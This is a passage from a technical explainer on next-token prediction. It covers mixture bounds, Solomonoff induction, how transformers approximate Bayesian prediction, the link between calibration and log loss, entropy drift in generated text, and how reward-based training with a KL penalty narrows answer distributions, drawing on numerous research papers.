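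In the example each hypothesis has a weight of 1/2, so the limit is 1 bit. After 0101, the mixture has a total loss of 1.83 bits and the coin hypothesis has 4, because the mixture gave alternation some weight. The surprising fifth symbol adds 4.17 bits to the mixture's loss and 1 bit to the coin's, bringing the totals to 6 and 5. Both predict 1/2 for every later symbol, so the difference stays at 1 bit.

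The limit grows very slowly with the number of hypotheses. A mixture of a million equally weighted hypotheses loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them, however long the text is. But all of the hypotheses may be poor. In the text 001100110011, for example, the second 0 rules out alternation. The mixture of alternation and coin then loses 1 bit on every later symbol, even though the pattern is easy to continue.

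The obvious remedy is to add hypotheses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed including every source that a computer program can describe. His method, Solomonoff induction, halves a source's prior weight for each additional bit in the shortest program that describes it. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the method's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits more than that of a predictor that knew the source from the start. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) concludes from this that the expected extra loss per symbol falls to zero as the text grows. A predictor designed for one source can still do better on that source. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of an endless row of zeros, on which Solomonoff induction has some loss and a program that predicts only zeros has none.

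No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever without printing another symbol and no general method can identify them all. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Sterkenburg simplifies, also rules out any computable substitute. For any predictor that a computer can run, a text can be built by running the predictor at each step and then writing whichever of the two symbols it gave the lower probability. A short addition to the predictor's own program produces this text, so some hypothesis describes it perfectly, yet the predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol.

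Some researchers nevertheless treat Solomonoff induction as the ideal that language models approach as they grow. Sterkenburg doubts that this means much. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and for any computable predictor one can invent a language in which it counts as an approximation to the ideal. Solomonoff induction is attractive because it eventually learns any computable pattern, but every approximation loses that property. In his view, only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible remains, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" His objection doesn't affect the mixture bound, which holds for any finite list of hypotheses and any weights. But it does mean that we learn very little about what a language model will predict by calling it an approximate Solomonoff predictor.

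### When the average is too expensive

A trained network can at best approximate the posterior average, even for a finite list of sources. Li and Teng showed that a small shortfall can hide very poor predictions on a rare source. Suppose all texts consist of zeros and ones, and a certain opening occurs in one text in a million but begins every text from one rare source. If a predictor is ideal except that it guesses fifty-fifty for the 1,000 symbols after this opening, its average total loss per text is at most 0.001 bits above the ideal. Nobody would notice that increase, even though the predictions for those 1,000 symbols are worthless on the rare source.

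If the average total loss is η bits above the minimum, the extra error on a source with prior weight *w* can be as large as a multiple of η/*w*. Averaged over all sources in their training proportions, the extra error is at most a multiple of η. Li and Teng suggest that this is why models can do very well on broad benchmarks and badly on rare tasks. Their theorem shows that such failures are possible at low loss, but it doesn't show that training produces them. If developers give a rare family of tasks a larger share of the training data, the same excess loss allows less error on those tasks.

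Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, tested how closely transformers, the networks behind today's language models, match the posterior average. They built MetaHMM, a family of 12,288 artificial sources. Each source is a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states by chance and emits a visible symbol in each. All the sources have 20 hidden states and 50 possible symbols, but they differ in a few choices, such as which cycles run through the states, the direction of those cycles, and which symbols each group of states emits. Because the family is finite and its structure is known, a computer can calculate the exact posterior average at every position.

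The team trained transformers with 1.1, 2.0, 6.3 and 25 million parameters on sequences of 200 symbols. They tested each network on 1,000 held-out sources by measuring the KL divergence between its prediction and the exact prediction, averaged over both directions. The networks matched the exact prediction almost perfectly at the first few symbols. The divergence then rose to a peak while the context was still short, and fell steadily afterwards. This peak appeared at every model size. Training on sequences of random length, which gives short contexts more weight, did not significantly reduce it.

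Early in a sequence, thousands of sources still fit the text, and the predictor has to average over all of them. Later only a few remain. The networks have the most trouble in the stretch where an ideal predictor is still identifying the source. A transformer does about the same amount of computation for each symbol, so Gagnon and colleagues argue that it has too little for the ambiguous positions and more than it needs for the clear ones. They suspect the networks do well on the very first symbols because there are few enough possible openings to memorize. By the mixture bound, an ideal predictor that starts with equal weights loses at most log₂ 12,288 = 13.6 bits over the whole sequence by not knowing the source.

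They also tried to relieve the bottleneck by sampling. A second network proposes possible sources given the text so far, the transformer predicts the next symbol for each proposal, and the program averages the results. With five samples, the smallest transformer came about as close to the ideal as the plain 6.3-million-parameter model, and more samples brought it closer. This comparison doesn't show that sampling reduces the total number of parameters needed, because the team deliberately made the second network larger than necessary and did not count its size. With the largest transformer, sampling did worse than the plain network no matter how many samples it drew. The plain network's errors at short contexts also shrank as it grew, so scale helps with ambiguity, although the bump remained at the largest size tested.

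Other experiments found almost no gap. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), the hidden source is a one-to-one pairing of symbols, like a substitution cipher. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters receives some of the pairs and predicts the partner of a new symbol. On 2,000 pairings that were not in its training data, the entropy of its predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits.

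How hard the posterior average is to compute depends on whether the sources have a structure that the network can exploit. The number of hypotheses can't explain the difference from MetaHMM, because just ten symbols allow 3.6 million possible pairings, about 300 times the number of MetaHMM sources. A network can average over these pairings without considering them one by one if it learns to give every unused partner the same probability. The hidden Markov models share some building blocks but offer no such simple rule.

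*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) offers similar evidence from a task closer to the alternating source and the coin, where the network must also infer which class of rule applies. A 2.8-million-parameter transformer came within 0.009 to 0.12 bits of the exact entropy, provided it could detect that kind of rule, such as shifting every symbol by the same amount.

Ambiguity makes predictions less accurate even when there is no hidden source to infer. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on artificial text in which the last two words determine the probabilities of the next. Among pairs of words that were equally common in the training text, the transformer's predictions were further from the true distribution when more words could follow the pair. It also consistently gave some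 probability to words that never follow.

Part of the trouble is that each training example shows only one continuation. When the team trained the network on the true probabilities instead, it improved markedly for pairs with many possible continuations and hardly at all for pairs with one. Lengthening the vector that represents the context had the same effect. In their simplified mathematical model, that vector needs about twice as many numbers as there are equally likely continuations. They found the same pattern when they compared models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters from OLMo-2, a family of language models trained on real text. The larger model stood in for the unknown true distribution, so this comparison measures only where the two models disagree.

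### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In all these cases the predictor is uncertain because the text leaves something open. A predictor can also be uncertain when the preceding text determines what comes next. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, then the first prime, then the second. The page's writer only has to choose two primes and multiply them, but a predictor has to factor the product to work out the primes, which takes far more work when they are large.

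Yudkowsky disputes the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. In his words, "there is no law" that a predictor need only be as intelligent as the source. For example, the results section of a scientific paper reports outcomes that perhaps no human could have predicted. An author may spend days on a passage that the model must predict with a few hundred steps of computation per word. Predicting a person's mistakes requires knowing that person well, even though the person makes them without trying. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if the resulting models thought as humans do.

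Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't be able to factor the product of two large primes. Suppose a line begins with 2,021, the product of two primes, the smaller prime comes next, and the predictor can't do long division. The smaller prime must be below 45, since 45 × 45 is 2,025. The last digit of 2,021 rules out 2 and 5, and the sum of its digits rules out 3. Eleven primes remain, from 7 to 43. If the predictor has no reason to prefer any of them, it should give each a probability of 1/11, for a loss of 3.46 bits.

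Any extra computation immediately lowers the loss. If the predictor can test 7 and rule it out, ten candidates remain and the loss falls to 3.32 bits. If it can test them all, it finds 43 and the loss is zero. Once 43 appears in the text, a single division gives 47. The same applies to large primes, so a predictor that can divide but not factor should be very unsure about the first prime and nearly certain about the second.

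Strictly speaking, the posterior average gives 43 a probability of 100% from the start, because no other prime fits. The formula describes a predictor that has worked out everything its information implies. A predictor with limited computation has to treat the result of an unfinished calculation much like a hidden state and spread its probability over the answers it can't yet exclude, so its best distribution depends on what it can compute as well as on what it has read.

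The difficulty comes from the order of the text. If the line read 43, 47, 2,021, multiplication would be enough to predict the last number. By the chain rule, the lowest possible total loss on the line is the same in either order, but reaching it takes much more computation when the product comes first. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi points out that people often report an outcome before the events that led to it. A record of a chess game may name the winner first, and a predictor of the moves then has to take that result into account.

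Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky the same day. He agreed that such a model is a predictor and would in the limit become much smarter than a human. But he thought the loss doesn't determine whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to" predict what a human would say or "via" predicting it. In the first case, the model works something out for itself and uses the answer to predict the text. In the second, it has learned to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, which lead it to correct answers for the same reason they lead people to them.

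Christiano proposed a way to test whether a model's ability comes from imitating human thought. The model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts the words of a person thinking through step by step what will happen. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from imitation. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. Direct forecasts can draw on knowledge about news stories that the model has and people lack, but he thought imitating human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable work.

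He also objected to comparing the difficulty of the two tasks. A perfect score on text prediction is far out of reach, so knowing what it would require doesn't help much in understanding a model that falls well short of it. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point. A model has limited capacity to divide among everything it could learn to predict, and he doubted that a sensible allocation would give much of it to strings that are nearly impossible to predict.

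Christiano's example was a game of rock paper scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Anyone who could factor large numbers could break this cipher. To play perfectly, the player must break it, so the game is in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player that ignores the encrypted message and picks at random wins a third of the time.

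## Is a calibrated predictor the same as a good one?

Suppose the rock paper scissors player who ignores the encrypted message also forecasts the opponent's move, and always gives rock, paper and scissors a probability of one third each. If the opponent plays all three equally often, these forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the player guess the next move, even though the message determines it.

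A predictor that always gives the true probabilities must be calibrated. In every context where it gives a word a 70% probability, the true probability is 70%, so the word follows in about 70% of those contexts. But a calibrated predictor need not give the true probabilities, because calibration concerns only the average over all the contexts that receive the same prediction, and those contexts may have little in common.

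Suppose the word "ferry" follows one context 90% of the time and another, equally common context 10% of the time. A predictor that always gives "ferry" a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the word follows half the time overall, but its log loss is 1 bit on every prediction. A predictor that tells the contexts apart, giving 90% after the first and 10% after the second, has an average log loss of 0.469 bits.

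### Three parts of the loss

The earlier proof split the expected loss in a single context into the entropy of the true distribution *p* and the KL divergence from predicting with *q*, which we can write as KL(*p*‖*q*). To bring in calibration, gather all the contexts in which the model makes the same prediction *q*, and let *r* be the average of their true distributions. So *r* is what really follows, on average, when the model predicts *q*, and the model is calibrated if *r* = *q*. For each context,

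KL(*p*‖*q*) = KL(*p*‖*r*) + Σ *p*(*x*) log [*r*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)].

Now average over the contexts in the group. In the last term *p* averages out to *r*, which turns the term into KL(*r*‖*q*). Over all groups, then,

expected loss = average entropy of *p* + average KL(*p*‖*r*) + average KL(*r*‖*q*).

The entropy is the uncertainty that remains after making full use of the context. KL(*p*‖*r*) measures the information in the context that the predictor ignores, and it is zero only if contexts that get the same prediction also have the same true distribution. KL(*r*‖*q*) measures miscalibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a similar decomposition for every proper scoring rule and use the 90% and 10% example. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the name "grouping loss" for the loss from ignored information, because it comes from grouping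 different contexts together.

Here is the split, in bits, for four ways of predicting "ferry" in the two contexts.

| Probability given to "ferry" in the two contexts | Entropy | Ignored information | Miscalibration | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.677 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.029 | 1.029 |

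The overconfident predictor in the second row is badly calibrated but still much better than the calibrated one that always gives 50%. Anyone with its track record can easily repair it by replacing every 99% with 90% and every 1% with 10%, without looking at the contexts. No such relabelling helps the predictor that always gives 50%, because its output is the same in both contexts. Recovering the information it ignores requires a different predictor, since recalibration can remove only miscalibration, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out.

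Even the entropy is irreducible only for someone who has nothing but the text. In the example of Maria at the bank, "ferry" had a probability of 0.1, so the entropy of whether it comes next is again 0.469 bits. Someone who knew which kind of bank it was would face 1 bit of uncertainty in the 20% of texts about rivers and none in the rest, or 0.2 bits on average. The other 0.269 bits come from not knowing this hidden state. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado separate out this part too, as a fourth term in their split.

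Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of a world model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) mentions the extreme case of a predictor that gives every token its overall frequency in the language, whatever the context. This predictor is perfectly calibrated but keeps no record of the text or the world. Likewise, in the texts about beakers, a predictor could give each instruction its average frequency without tracking which beakers are empty. Tracking them would separate contexts that the simpler predictor treats as the same, so a predictor with a world model ignores less information but need not be better calibrated.

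Real language models seem to be nearly calibrated but to leave much of the information in their context unused. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 published models, the log loss on fresh text fell by less than 0.34%. Their method may have missed some miscalibration, so the possible reduction could be larger. The loss also falls steadily from smaller to larger models, and if all of them are nearly calibrated, most of that improvement must come from using the context better.

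Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so it is hard to measure how much information a model still fails to use. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure part of it by combining separately trained models of similar size. The combined prediction has a lower loss than the models do on average, because their individual errors partly cancel. The method can't detect errors that all the models share. The part it measures shrinks slowly, by roughly 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in model size, while the estimated part due to shared errors shrinks faster.

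### Why an imperfect model can be calibrated

A network can be calibrated even if it falls short of the true distribution. The proof that minimizing log loss yields the true distribution applies only to the best possible predictor, and no trained network is that good. But Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, found that a much weaker condition is enough for calibration.

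Suppose a model gives 70% to many yes-or-no events and only 60% of them happen. Replacing each 70% with 60% would lower the log loss by about 0.033 bits per prediction. If 70% of them do happen, then 70% is already the best single number for that group. So under any strictly proper scoring rule, a predictor of yes-or-no events is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function of its own output would lower its expected loss. This is a kind of local optimality, and a calibrated predictor may still be far from the best one.

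A network can't compute arbitrarily jagged functions of its output, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version that allows only gradual changes. Let *g* be the most that any gradual adjustment of the logit can lower the log loss, in natural-logarithm units. Let *s* be a smoothed calibration error: the largest average product of the predictor's miss (the outcome, 0 or 1, minus the probability) and any gradual function of the logit that stays between −1 and 1. Then

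2*s*² ≤ *g* ≤ 4*s*.

For example, if no gradual adjustment lowers the loss by more than 0.0002, the calibration error is at most 0.01, however much of the context the model ignores. Conversely, if a model is calibrated, such adjustments can lower its loss only slightly.

Minimizing log loss does not guarantee this condition. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Half the data points have the label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, while the other half have the label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. No S-shaped curve can match these steps. Predicting 50% everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but training produces a sloping, miscalibrated curve, which has a lower loss because it uses some of the information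 in each point's position.

A deep network can adjust its own output with only a few more layers' worth of computation, so if a simple adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, training should already have found it. Błasiok and colleagues prove this for an idealized procedure that minimizes squared error plus a complexity penalty, provided adjusting the output adds little complexity. It is a plausible guess for networks trained in practice.

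It also matters which data the model is locally optimal on. Older image classifiers were trained repeatedly on small sets of pictures until they fitted those sets perfectly, and many were badly overconfident on new pictures. Lowering their confidence would have reduced the loss on new pictures but not on the training data. Language models learn from so much text that the two losses are close, and their developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Classifier developers often care only about the error rate, so they keep training while the loss on new pictures rises.

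### From tokens to meanings

A model might answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Calibration on single tokens doesn't show whether the total probability of these answers is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, extends the argument from local optimality to groups of answers with the same meaning.

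They use a collapsing function, which assigns every possible answer to a class, so that all three strings above go into the class "Paris". The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of the strings in it. The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely class. The model is calibrated in this sense if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, the most likely class is correct 70% of the time. A collapsing function can group answers by meaning or in any other way.

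Nakkiran and colleagues then prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of a certain kind can lower its log loss on whole answers. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the most likely class by the same factor, which depends only on the model's confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, a factor of about 0.64 brings the class down to 60%.

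But a language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to begin this adjustment before the answer is on the page. The right change to a token's probability depends on where that token is likely to lead. If *g* is the chance that the answer ends up in the likeliest class after this token, and *f* is the factor for the whole class, then the token's probability must be multiplied by

1 − *g* + *fg*

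before rescaling. With *f* at 0.64, an opening "Paris" that always leads to a Paris answer gets a multiplier of 0.64, and an opening "Rome" that never does gets 1. "It's", which leads to Paris 70% of the time, gets 0.75. To compute these multipliers, the model must be able to predict its own answers from partial ones, and even from the question alone. It does not need to know the correct answer.

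The theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers. A model can plausibly do this for a question about capitals. It is much less likely to manage it for a maths problem that it works out step by step, because it usually can't predict the final answer until it has done the work.

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| Calibration over classes of answers is equivalent to having nothing to gain from the adjustments | Proved |
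| Training on text leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed; Błasiok and others proved a related result for idealized training in 2024 |
| If a model can predict its own distribution of answers, the adjustments are easy to learn | Conjectured; the proof shows only that a small circuit could compute them |

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition directly on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small add-on to each model to read a grade-school maths question and predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers. They did this for three styles of answer: a single word, a sentence, and step-by-step reasoning. Where the add-on came closer to the model's real distribution, the model also tended to be better calibrated, as the theory predicts, though this is a correlation across only 15 combinations of model and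 style. Broader measurements on base models mostly agree with the theory.

The theory is also limited to the probability of the most likely class. Calibrating the probabilities of all classes would require a much larger family of adjustments, probably too large to learn. The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on, for example, a test built from common human misconceptions.

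### Good tokens, bad pages

A perfect next-token predictor would also assign the right probabilities to whole books, but real models are slightly wrong at every token, and the errors can build up. In training, the context is always text that somebody wrote. When the model generates text, it continues its own output, including any odd tokens it has sampled, and it may never have learned what should follow them.

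A model is entropy calibrated if the average entropy of its predictions on text it generates equals its average log loss on human text. Generated text tends to be incoherent when the entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that if a model's next-token predictions are fully calibrated on human text, their average entropy on that text equals the loss. Any gap between entropy and loss when such a model generates text must therefore come from the change in context from human text to its own.

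In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), Braverman, Chen and colleagues introduced entropy calibration and found a large gap between models' perplexity on human text and on their own text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and can be thought of as the number of equally likely next words. For GPT-2, then a leading model, it was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on the model's own text, or 4.6 and 5.9 bits per word. They also note that a predictor based only on word frequencies has no such drift, since nothing it writes can change its predictions. So entropy calibration, like ordinary calibration, does not guarantee quality.

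A model with a small error per token can still generate bad text. Consider a model that is perfect except for a one-in-a-thousand chance at every token of derailing into nonsense. Human text never derails this way, so the flaw adds only about 0.001 in natural-logarithm units per token to the model's loss on it, which would be very hard to notice. But the model derails somewhere in 63% of the thousand-token texts it generates. Braverman and colleagues prove a general bound on the gap between entropy and loss, which grows with the square root of the product of the error per token and the length of the text. For an error of 0.001 and a length of 1,000 tokens, the bound gives no guarantee because it is larger than the greatest entropy a token can have.

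One might hope that bigger models trained on more text would simply grow out of this. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, first studied a toy version of the question. A model stores counts of *m* words from a source in which the *i*-th most common word has a probability proportional to 1/*i*^α. It then generates words in proportion to its counts. If it produces a word it saw only once in training, it doesn't know how to go on and derails. The chance of producing such a word falls in proportion to

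*m*^(1/α − 1).

When α is 1.5, cutting this chance tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. When α is close to 1, as it is for ordinary text, more data barely reduces it, because there are always more rare words that haven't appeared yet.

Cao and colleagues then measured the gap in base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a human text, plus the task or writing prompt if there was one, and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. In the table below, an exponent of −0.10 means that the gap is proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so it shrinks as models get larger.

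| Kind of text | α | Exponent in the toy model | Older families (Llama 2, Pythia) | Newer families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Solutions to coding problems | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the gap to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much data. Entropy rose as the generated texts went on, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. On articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

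The agreement with the toy model is suggestive, but it is based on only three kinds of text. The formula also holds only for α above 1, so its prediction for Wikipedia is best read as "no improvement". Changes in training data may explain the newer model families' better exponents, as Cao and colleagues suspect. Even these newer models date from 2024.

Chatbots nevertheless write long, coherent texts. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduce the entropy of generated text. In the largest models, instruction tuning makes the entropy too low. Both methods make text more coherent but less varied. They also raise the log loss on human text, which means the model gives less probability to some of what people write.

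In principle, this drawback is avoidable. Braverman and colleagues proved that a model whose entropy doesn't match its loss can always be improved by raising the probability it gives each complete text to a suitable power and rescaling. This closes the gap and lowers the loss. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, so it isn't one of the easy improvements that, by the argument from local optimality, training might be expected to have found already.

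Cao and colleagues prove that a token-by-token substitute exists. It reweights each candidate token according to how much entropy the rest of the text would have if the model chose it. Candidates likely to lead to nonsense lose probability. The log loss doesn't rise, and the remaining gap per token is at most about twice the error in predicting this future entropy, plus a small error from fitting the weights. The theorem assumes that somebody can train accurate predictors of future entropy in a reasonable time. It also needs a separate predictor for each position and each candidate token, so 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 would require 100 million predictors.

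*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) presents a practical version that looks only a limited number of tokens ahead, and only for the few candidates that could be chosen. This version did better than the standard ways of choosing tokens in creative writing, summarization and grade-school maths. So the model's own predictions already contain at least part of the information needed to keep a text on course.

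*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025; a different Cao) gives a more optimistic theorem about next-token training itself. It covers tests that use a context and the next *k* tokens to distinguish human continuations from generated ones, for example by checking whether a calculation is correct. The paper proves that minimizing next-token loss can produce a model whose continuations no test up to a given size can distinguish from human ones by more than a chosen margin ε. The proof is for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory.

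The argument again relies on the absence of easy improvements. If a test detected a difference larger than ε, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags would reduce the loss per token by at least ε²/(4*k*). A slightly larger network could build in the test and make this correction. So a developer can train networks of increasing size and stop when the next size up lowers the loss by less than this amount. The smaller network must then pass every such test, and the developer doesn't need to know what the tests are. For *k* = 100 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.000025 in natural-logarithm units.

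The required network size grows only polynomially with *k* and doesn't depend on the length of the document. But the bound on the network's running time grows faster than exponentially with *k*, and the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each network size. Every test also starts from a human-written context, so the theorem covers a thousand-token text that a model writes on its own only if *k* is at least 1,000. For *k* that large, the bound on running time is enormous.

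## Are trained language models calibrated?

Base models are mostly well calibrated when they answer a question directly, but the chatbots built from them are mostly overconfident. Both statements depend on which probabilities one checks and against what. Some results that seem to conflict come from comparing a model with different targets.

### Base models answering questions

The broadest measurements come from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, whose theory covers calibration over answers with the same meaning. The paper reports more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models from four families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The four question sets were grade-school maths, harder maths mostly at competition level, trivia, and short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

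Each prompt began with five example answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. For every question, the team sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence in that answer is 70%.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, with even models under a billion parameters doing well, and a base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A small model can be well calibrated because its 50 answers to a hard question tend to differ from one another, which makes its confidence as low as its accuracy.

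Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident in maths. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but the model often had only moderate confidence in it. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right number, and the other 20 go wrong in different places and end at different numbers. The model's confidence in the right number is then 60%, although the most common answer to such problems is right nearly every time. The answers differ because of slips in the working, and comparing the chains removes most of the doubt about which answer is right.

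Nakkiran and colleagues' theory allows for this miscalibration, because a model usually can't predict which answer it will reach until it has done the reasoning. The same base models were calibrated when they had to answer maths problems immediately.

### Guessing the next word as people do

A second line of research compares models' predictions with people's guesses of the next word, and base models do much worse on this comparison. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) uses the Provo Corpus, a set of 55 short English passages. About 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points, having read the text up to that point. Ilia and Aziz sampled words from several models at the same points and compared each model's distribution with the human one by total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it is 0 for identical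 distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common.

The average distance from the human guesses was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for BLOOM, a base model with 176 billion parameters, and 0.76 for the ChatGPT of the time, which had gone through post-training. Two random halves of the human guesses differed by 0.42, so a distance of zero was not attainable. The researchers had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to bring it to the human level. These models are old, but *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) still reports that large models diverge meaningfully from people, and that model size and the amount of training both affect the fit.

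On the same passages, GPT-2 was almost perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Measured against the passages' actual words, GPT-2 had an ECE of 0.02, while the distribution of human guesses had an ECE of 0.14. Ilia and Aziz conclude that researchers shouldn't use ECE where several continuations are plausible.

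The two results are compatible because calibration averages over contexts, whereas the distance compares distributions one context at a time. The earlier predictor, for example, gave "ferry" a 50% probability in two contexts where the true probabilities were 90% and 10%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its distance from the true distribution is 0.4 in both contexts.

The targets also differ, because GPT-2 learned from what writers wrote, while the 40 people said what they expected. A writer may prefer a word that few readers would guess, so a model with the exact probabilities of written text could still be far from the guesses. Human guesses are also a coarse measure. If a word has a probability of 1%, there is a two-in-three chance that none of 40 people will name it. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found evidence that this low resolution is one reason why model probabilities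 predict reading effort better than human guesses do.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that one has to say what a model should match before calling it miscalibrated. Its confidence in a claim should match how often such claims are correct, and the variety of its stories or opinions should match the variety in some reference population. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

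Ilia and Aziz suspected that models match human guesses poorly because training data usually contains only one continuation per context. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested this by training GPT-2 and a post-trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human guesses from part of the Provo Corpus. The table gives the models' average distance from human guesses on held-out passages.

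| Further training on | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| the words in the passages | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| only the most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| all the guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| (two halves of the human guesses) | 0.443 | 0.443 |

More training on the passages' own words barely changed either model, as one would expect if predicting readers' guesses is a different task from predicting written text. For GPT-2, training on only the most common guess produced nearly all of the improvement, so seeing several continuations per context mattered little. It mattered more for Mistral, but Mistral also became worse at factual questions with a single right answer, perhaps because it had learned to vary its answers where it shouldn't.

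### Why rewards favour one answer

Suppose a network can't tell the questions in some group apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. If the network answers A with probability *q*, its expected reward for correctness is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*.

This is a straight line in *q*, so the best choice is always to answer A. Log loss, by contrast, is a curve that is lowest at *q* = 0.6.

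Reinforcement learning moves the network along this line. It samples answers, raises the probability of those with above-average reward, and lowers the probability of the rest. A network that starts out calibrated, with 60% on A and 40% on B, has an average reward of 0.52. A's average reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so training shifts probability from B to A and continues to do so until B's probability is almost zero.

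Developers often limit this drift by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀ be the starting distribution, π the new one, *R*(*y*) the expected reward for answer *y*, and β the weight of the penalty. Training then maximizes

Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β KL(π‖π₀).

To find the optimum, define a new distribution

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π₀ = *Z* π\* exp(−*R*/β) into the penalty turns the whole objective into

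β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the optimum is π\*. This is the starting distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had versions of the formula by 2007, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

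In the example, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² = 11.1, which turns a 60/40 split into about 92/8.

| Penalty weight β | A / B at the optimum |
|---|---|
| no reward, starting point | 60 / 40 |
| 1 | 65 / 35 |
| 0.5 | 69 / 31 |
| 0.1 | 92 / 8 |
| 0.05 | 98.8 / 1.2 |

A is still right only 60% of the time, so at 92/8 the expected log loss is 1.51 bits, up from 0.97 bits at the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximizing expected reward itself creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and the penalty only counteracts it.

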